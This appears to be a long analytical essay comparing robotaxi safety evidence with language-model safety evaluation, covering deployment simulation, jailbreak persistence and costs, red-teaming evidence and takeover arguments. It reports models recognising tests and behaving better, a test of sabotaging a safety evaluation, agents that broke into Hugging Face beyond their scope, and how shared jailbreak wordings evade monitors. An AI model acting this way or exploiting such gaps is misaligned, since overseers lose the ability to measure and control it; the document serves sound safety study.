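In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system on a simulated highway. They trained the surrounding traffic to imitate drivers in videos of real highways, and they measured danger by how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. After each round, they shifted the traffic towards conditions like those in the most dangerous runs, so that the next round produced more dangerous runs.

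The sampling method that O'Kelly and colleagues used produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary simulation. Their simulator also ran faster than real time on many processors, and they put the total speedup over road testing at 10 to 300 times per processor. Most of the speedup can therefore come from computing power. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles of driving, and a twentyfold improvement in sampling would still leave about 550 million.

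The evidence that the traffic was realistic came partly from an earlier study, which found that the learning method reproduced the speeds, lane changes and hard braking of human drivers in the same highway data. This evidence is useful, but it concerns how people normally drive. Neither it nor the speed-up shows that a driverless car would have accidents on a real highway as often as it does in the simulator.

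### What a simulator has to get right

Before developers can use a simulator's results as evidence of a car's crash rate, they have to check several parts of the simulator, including how it models the sensors. A simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects can't show whether the cameras would have picked up a pedestrian in the rain. To check the sensor model, developers can recreate a real drive in the simulator and compare what the software detects there with what it detected on the road.

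Simulated road users also have to react realistically. A simulator will undercount crashes if its drivers always brake when a robotaxi cuts in front of them, and overcount crashes if they never do. Replays are especially unreliable for this because the recorded drivers can't react to the robotaxi at all.

Simulated driving can stand in for real driving only if dangerous events happen about as often in the simulator as on real roads. Liu and colleagues, who tested Autoware at the University of Michigan, adjust how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. They assume that doubling the frequency of a mistake doubles the crashes it causes. A developer should also compare the simulator with statistics from another city or a later year, because a match with the statistics used for tuning is not independent evidence.

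The most important check is whether the simulator predicts real outcomes. He, Jia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that a system may fail in scenes where a model of its surroundings had shown it to be safe. A developer should therefore publish predictions before the real results are known and rely on the simulator only for the kinds of claim it gets right. Accurate predictions of low-speed rear-end crashes, for example, don't show that a simulator can predict crashes involving pedestrians in fog.

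### OpenAI's replay of old conversations

OpenAI has tried this with language models by replaying conversations that users had with an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after them.
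2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each listed kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The researchers had about 200,000 real conversations with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts, which came too late to help decide whether to release the model.

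| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting it as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row gives the strongest support for the method, because lying about tools became three times as common and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. The last row shows its worst failure. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The median error across all the forecasts was only a factor of 1.5.

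Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of misbehavior in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

Those percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, from three releases combined, and they cover only disallowed content. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model gave a bad reply in the tests, so they could not predict a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). For GPT-5.4 alone, each was right in 7 of 9. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 cases are a better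 guide to how much to trust a forecast.

The simulation also failed to beat a much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4 on the average score that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The simpler forecast was that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. It also did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, so it may still be useful as a warning of large changes.

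### Finding the cause of a bad forecast

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so apart from chance, any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from flaws in the simulator. These flaws explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

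A developer could run the same check before a release, using the current model. If the simulator can't reproduce that model's known rate of some misbehaviour, there is little reason to trust its forecast of that misbehaviour in the next model. Robotaxi companies could also test whether their current software has the same crash rate in the simulator as on the road.

### Behaviour that the replays miss

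OpenAI's method can't reliably measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For misbehaviour that nobody had listed, the GPT-5.4 search could rule out only kinds that appeared in more than about one in 35,000 replies, and only if it detected every kind that appeared at least ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling. Extrapolation could also help.

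The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. A real user might challenge a false answer, or believe it and ask for more. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But some harms may develop over a long conversation, and every replayed conversation had been with the older model until the simulated reply. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 were about three times as common as forecast, although flaws in the simulator may also explain this.

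Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent use the real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding work. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated sessions side by side to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, when it had all of them.

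This result is impressive, but it describes typical sessions. The researchers also improved the simulator by repeatedly testing it against the judge, and a better judge might still tell the difference. The simulator is likely to be least reliable when an agent does something no earlier agent has done, because there is no record of how the real system would respond. This happens when agents go beyond their assigned scope, as those that broke into Hugging Face did.

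New abilities cause a similar problem with users. If a model is the first that can make bank payments, old conversations will contain few requests for them. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The developer holds the best data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had larger errors than forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, their average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't. Outsiders' graders usually can't, though the difference between 2.5 and 3.1 could be due to chance. Public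 conversations can give a rough idea of which problems are common, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two models.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models add a problem that ordinary road simulation doesn't have. A driving system doesn't recognize that it is being tested, so if the simulator reproduces what the sensors would detect, the system should respond as it would on the road. A language model, however, may recognize from a prompt that it is being tested and then behave better than it would with a real user. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and his colleagues, reports that models often recognize tests, an ability called evaluation awareness.

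Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also checked how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment, and how often it referred to oversight more generally, for example to what a grader would reward.

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Standard tests |
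|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first row may overstate the problem. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider this unprompted, and the separate copy relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The 27% in the second row comes almost entirely from one test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. But these figures could also be too low, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

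A model's awareness of oversight matters most when it changes what the model does. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions rated the influence of thoughts about oversight from 0 to 100. The average was about 50 in tests for scheming and 73 in tests for cheating on a task, but less than 0.1 in real conversations. These ratings don't prove that the model would have acted differently without those thoughts, but they are a good reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in such tests would behave as well in ordinary use.

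In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the standard laboratory test and fully controlled pollution only while the test was running. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, repeating the same recognisable test gives a more precise measurement of behaviour during the test, which can differ from behaviour in real use.

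European regulators responded by adding emissions tests on public roads. Replaying real conversations is the closest equivalent for a chatbot, and in OpenAI's measurements the replays looked no more like tests than real conversations did. But ordinary users almost never give a model the chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, so developers have to invent such situations. In the sabotage test, GPT-5.2's reasoning 44% of the time referred to being in an alignment test, the highest rate among the tests the researchers tried.

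## Do the statistics still hold when users try to cause harm?

A crash rate can predict future crashes because road hazards don't respond to a car's weaknesses. If a robotaxi misjudges an unusual kind of trailer once every million miles, such trailers don't become more common as a result, so the fault will keep causing about one failure per million miles until the traffic changes or an engineer fixes it.

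People who want a language model's help with a crime respond to its weaknesses. They can change a refused request and try again, and they can reuse and share a request that works. Suppose that a certain wording always gets past a model's safeguards, but ordinary users happen to use it in only one conversation in a million. With 10 million conversations a week, the model gives about 10 harmful answers, mostly to people who have no use for them. Then someone posts the wording online, and 500 people each use it 20 times a week. The model now gives about 10,000 harmful answers a week, a thousand times as many, although the model itself hasn't changed. The earlier rate was accurate only while nobody knew about the wording.

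### What persistence does to a small probability

If each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
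| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

By the rule of three, 3,000 failed test attacks rule out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successful attacks is therefore little reassurance against an attacker who tries as many times as the tester did.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards.) If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 5 of them for a 90% chance of success against Sol and 26 against Astra. That is an improvement, but a program could make 26 attempts in minutes. OpenAI also has safeguards that check what the model writes, so an attacker who gets past the refusals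 may still fail.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A 1% success rate might mean that every request works 1% of the time, or that 1% of requests always work and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same request 100 times is no better than sending it once. With a separate probability for each query, as in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the chance of at least one success is

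1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₖ*).

A few unusually effective queries can account for most of this risk. Attackers also learn, which can matter more than persistence. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to make the next attempt 10% more likely to work than the last. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 70%, compared with 5% if the attacker learned nothing.

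### Deliberate interference with driverless cars

People also interfere with driverless cars on purpose. A crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. Others have obstructed robotaxis to stop them moving, and researchers have shown that altered road signs can fool image-recognition software. A crash caused by a vandal would count towards a fleet's crash rate, but the rate reflects only how much people have interfered so far.

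Car engineers therefore assess deliberate attacks separately from accidents. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 can judge how feasible an attack is without accident statistics, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a process for detecting and responding to cyberattacks.

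Most physical interference with driverless cars takes a lot of effort and risk for what it achieves. Someone who alters a road sign has to go there, risks arrest, and usually gains nothing. They endanger only the cars that pass before someone repairs the sign. Someone attacking a chatbot can make thousands of cheap attempts from home, and a success may bring money from fraud or help with a weapon. Other people can copy a successful attack the same day.

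A remote attack on a robotaxi company's software would be much more like an attack on a chatbot, because one weakness could affect thousands of cars at once. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles provide almost no evidence of how hard such an attack would be.

### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that OpenAI has brought in outside experts to do this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and gives the developer something to fix. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the attack may have been poor.

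Kaur shows that a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would have succeeded more often against an unsafe model. Suppose a red-team campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth (0.1/0.9) of what they were. Someone who initially thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should now put that probability at 10%.

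Now suppose the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, as it might if the red team counted every answer that broke a rule, however harmless. A failed campaign would then multiply the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds, and the probability would fall only from 50% to 40%.

| Chance of success against an unsafe model | Chance against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
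|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 50% |

Five failures of the second campaign are slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first, even though both campaigns succeed against unsafe models 90% of the time. The success rate that red teams usually report therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence from their failures is. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the point, but they also show how informative a good red team could be. In a test that has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, one failure of the first campaign is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts.

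The calculation counts each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different person or program that has no information from the first. Treating the 100 prompts as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

To learn how often a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, red-teamers need to try it on one. Kaur calls a reference model that testers know has the dangerous ability a "positive control", and says that developers often build such models but almost never report the results. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than the control did. Learning how often the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model is harder still, because testers first have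 to know that some model is acceptable.

### Hours and dollars to break a safeguard

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. That result can't show which systems are better protected, so AISI also records how long its experts take to find one.

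Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But there is one measurement per system, and it shows only that the model answered, not that its answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

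Other systems and subjects have improved less. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker says that the latest models from some developers take about 30 minutes to break, while those from others take about five hours. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

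*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak four AI models. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It estimates that finding a universal jailbreak that worked across every subject would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, and that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI warns that this does not certify either model as secure, and that human experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

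The results for Sol show how much an effort figure depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing so far, often within hours. AISI's testers could see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and its verdicts live, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch. The two results are therefore consistent, but a developer that quoted only the $14,000 would make its model look much harder to break than one that quoted only the hours.

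Effort figures can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This method could replace hours of expert work with computing time. A useful figure therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker's skill, tools and access, similar to the factors ISO/SAE 21434 considers for cars. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but gives no estimate of the hours or money needed to jailbreak it.

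### How long a weakness stays open

Even an accurate effort figure measures only the effort needed for the first success. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, the effort averages about 25 seconds per person. The total harm depends heavily on how soon the developer notices and fixes the weakness. At the earlier example's rate of 10,000 harmful answers a week, there would be about 1,400 if the developer fixed the problem in a day and 80,000 if the fix took eight weeks.

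OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on specialised chips) searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that weakness, but not that few others remain. AISI kept finding new jailbreaks as OpenAI blocked the old ones, and expects further testing to find more.

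We could learn more from these repairs if OpenAI published how long each round of attacks took. If AISI needed 3 hours in the first round, 10 in the second and 40 in the third, the repairs would probably be making the system harder to break. If it needed about 3 hours every time, they would be fixing individual flaws without doing much to slow the next attacker. Aircraft software engineers use the time between failures in a similar way. A red team gets better with practice, though, so the system could have improved somewhat even if the time stayed constant.

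Developers can't repair a model in this way after publishing its weights. AISI notes that users can then easily remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and switch off any separate monitor.

### Limits on one user

Repeated attempts also make a user easier to catch. If a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 99.5% chance of detecting at least one of 50 attempts. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors, and it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. If the developer in the earlier example blocked each account after three harmful answers, the 500 people could obtain 1,500 answers in total, instead of 10,000 every week. However, they could open new accounts, so the limit depends on how well the developer checks users' identities.

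Monitoring is much less effective against someone who copies a jailbreak that already evades it. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity content they should have flagged, and 94.8% of the biological content. If the misses were independent, three harmful cybersecurity requests would all go undetected 0.7% of the time. But if the three requests share a wording, and a wording that escapes once always escapes, they would all go undetected 19.4% of the time.

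OpenAI also reserves its most sensitive biological and cybersecurity help for users it has vetted. This reduces the number of people who can try to misuse that help, but a criminal who gets through the vetting, or steals a vetted account, faces fewer restrictions.

Limits work best when the developer can cap the damage directly. The retailer's refund agent, for example, can't refund more than $20,000 a day, however often customers trick it. The developer can't cap the harm from dangerous information this way, because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs, and the developer can't take it back.

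For such information, AISI argues that strong safeguards can still delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall, so others will eventually offer the same help with weaker safeguards. Until then, defenders can prepare, for example by using a new model to find software flaws and fixing them before criminals have a model that can find them too.

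## What can past accidents say about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Crash records help to predict future crashes because there are many crashes and most are independent of each other. Each crash also harms a limited number of people, so others survive to investigate it, repair the software and change the rules. A catastrophe caused by AI might have none of these features.

### A million copies with one defect

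Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a system. The copies might fail independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day, or they might share a defect that has a one-in-a-million chance each day of making them all fail at once. Either way, the average is one failure a day.

| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | 63% | 0.0001% |
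| Chance of no failure in 1,000 days | practically zero | 99.9% |
| Copies that fail on a bad day | 5 or 6 on the worst day in 1,000 | 1 million |

After 1,000 days without a failure, an analyst who treated the copies as independent would count a billion days of failure-free use. The rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than three in a billion per copy per day. With the shared defect, the true rate is more than 300 times that limit.

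The analyst should have counted 1,000 trials, one for each day, which show only that the daily probability is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million days, or about 8,200 years. Running more copies would not shorten that time.

### Common causes in robotaxi fleets

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one defect or event makes many copies of a system fail together. Driverless fleets have already had such failures. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

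In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautions that some were ordinary traffic delays, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. SFCTA puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, while Waymo's filing gives 829. SFCTA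 may have counted stops rather than cars.

The cars did well at individual junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But they got into trouble as a group because they all depended on the same remote staff.

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, but we can use invented numbers to show how such a system breaks down. Suppose that 800 cars each need help once every four hours, and that the staff can answer 600 requests an hour, three times the normal demand. If a blackout makes each moving car ask for help every half hour, the queue will grow until about 500 cars are waiting, each for about 50 minutes. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve if the operator treats every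 car as independent.

A fault in the operator's own system can also stop a fleet. An outage in Wuhan on March 31 affected at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

Waymo's school-bus recall had a different pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on while the bus's stop arm was still out. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. Waymo knows of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions.

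Every Waymo car had the same defect, but it appeared only when a car encountered a school bus. The failures therefore came one at a time, and Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks. A shared defect is much more dangerous when a single event can trigger it in every system at once, because there may be no small failures before the large one.

A defect can also go unnoticed for a long time because its trigger is rare. The recall over flooded roads covers 3,791 vehicles with systems dating back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The first event in the report's chronology involved a single car on April 20, 2026.

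Copies of an AI model share nearly everything, and agents can also influence each other, so analysts can't treat them as independent trials. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.5, the correction used for similar prompts suggests that all 1,200 provide about as much information as two independent agents.

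### When the largest event outweighs the rest

Past accidents can be a misleading guide to future losses if they vary enough in size, even when they are independent. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when rare, very large events make up much of the total. Deaths in wars and epidemics are standard examples.

A simple model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*α*, where *m* is the smallest loss that analysts count. A lower *α* means a heavier tail. If *α* is above 1, the worst fraction *q* of events accounts for *q*^(1 − 1/*α*) of the expected loss.

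| *α* | Share of expected loss from the worst event in 1,000 | From the worst in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 28% |

In a record of 1,000 events, there is a 37% chance that none belongs to the worst 0.1%. Their absence hardly matters if *α* is 3, but if *α* is 1.1, those events cause more than half of the expected loss, so the average loss in a record without them will typically be less than half the true average. The analyst could not detect this from the data, because the average can look stable for years until one event multiplies it.

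If *α* is 1 or less, the model has no finite average. Real losses can't exceed the whole population, so a real average exists, but it depends heavily on the worst possible event. Nobody has enough data to estimate *α* for harm from AI. Even a thousand chatbot errors would be a poor guide to the worst disasters if those had a different cause, such as an agent that escapes its developer's control. Limiting the largest loss, as the retailer does with its daily cap on refunds, is often easier than estimating its probability.

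### The argument that there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the decisive test of a highly capable AI can happen only once. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. While an AI is too weak to overpower people, they can study it, catch its mistakes and retrain it.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be able to overpower them.
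3. People have to do all their testing before then, when the AI has no real opportunity to take control.
4. If the AI turns out to have the wrong aims once it has that opportunity, nobody will be able to correct it.
5. The methods that shape its aims therefore have to work the first time.

They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. In the example of the million copies, the AI's aims would be the shared defect and the opportunity to take control would be the trigger. A billion ordinary conversations provide very little evidence about what a model would do with that opportunity, because none of them contained it.

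Artificial tests can include a fake opportunity, but the model may detect that it is fake. Kaur describes a statistical limit that applies here. If a model follows a single policy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that policy, so even a huge number of them can show only a limited amount about the model's safety.

The argument is less convincing where it assumes a sharp line between an AI that cannot take over and one that can. An AI's abilities may grow unevenly, so it might try to escape control, get part of the way and fail. That would give people a warning, and perhaps several. Other AI systems might also help people stop it, although they would be little use if they had the same flaw.

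A single try can also succeed, as it has for many space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further claim, that training shapes an AI's aims so indirectly that they will almost certainly differ from what its developers wanted. Someone who accepted the five steps but thought training was 99% likely to produce safe aims would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. That would still be an appalling risk to take with everyone's life, but it is far below the near-certainty in the book's title.

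### The case for gradual harm and correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that people would give an AI control of something important only after it had worked reliably in less important jobs, where a badly flawed system would fail first. They recognise that a system might behave well only until it gained power, but treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

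OpenAI makes a related argument for iterative deployment, its term for releasing a series of gradually more capable models. It says this lets a developer learn from each model before releasing the next and gives society time to adapt.

The school-bus defect fits this expectation well. It appeared in a setting where the cars could still avoid a collision, and Waymo had a fix on every affected vehicle within two months of the first known event. But the fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 9 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

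At least one of the later cases involved a human mistake. According to a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. The federal investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Developers shouldn't assume they can quickly correct a subtle fault in a model's aims when a company can struggle to correct a visible one in a few thousand cars it owns.

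The Hugging Face attack supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since the agents misbehaved before they could do irreparable damage, and investigators could study what happened. But nobody had chosen to give those agents access to Hugging Face. They took it during a developer's test of its own models. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection against an agent that breaks out of a laboratory.

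A short calculation can help to locate the disagreement. Suppose a model has a flaw that will eventually cause a catastrophe unless people correct it. Let *w* be the chance that it first causes a failure that people notice and survive, and *f* the chance that they then fix it properly. The chance of catastrophe is

1 − *wf*.

If *w* and *f* are both 90%, the chance is 19%. If the model usually hides the flaw, so that *w* is only 20% while *f* stays at 90%, the chance is 82%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect *w* to be high, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be low for the flaws that matter most. Careless mistakes, such as the school-bus defect, do little to settle this disagreement because the system doesn't conceal them.

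### How nuclear engineers study accidents without waiting for them

Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence when tests without failures can't establish that a harm is rare enough. Nuclear engineers have long had to do this, because they can't wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate.

One of their tools is the fault tree, which starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Take an imaginary reactor that melts down only if three things happen. It loses outside power, which has a 5% chance each year, both emergency generators fail, with a 2% chance for each, and the staff fail to restore power in time, with a 10% chance. If all of these are independent, the annual probability of a meltdown is

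0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. Now suppose that 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel. The chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%, and a meltdown becomes more than three times as likely. A second generator is therefore less valuable than it looks if it shares a weakness with the first.

Precursor analysis applies the same kind of model to things that actually went wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a programme since 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts rank events by their conditional core damage probability, or by how much the events raised the probability of core damage. They take the failure that happened as given and work out how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well.

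The NRC counts an equipment fault at a plant as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Its list of precursors for 2024 includes an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York that leaked lubricating oil through a failed gasket. Six months without one generator would add about 50 in a million to the probability of a meltdown in the imaginary reactor, even if the plant never lost outside power in that time.

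Precursors can provide much more information than an absence of disasters. If 100 reactors have a total of ten precursors a year, and each precursor had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a meltdown, analysts should expect a meltdown about once every 1,000 years. Forty years without a meltdown would show, by the rule of three, only that meltdowns happen less than once every 13 years.

The estimate depends on whether analysts thought of the right sequence of events, and the warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time to prevent serious damage. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the operators misread the situation and part of the core melted.

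Some accident sequences will always be missing from the model, so engineers also rely on containment. They build the shell around a reactor to withstand more pressure than they expect from the worst accident they plan for. This margin can protect people even if an accident begins in a way nobody predicted.

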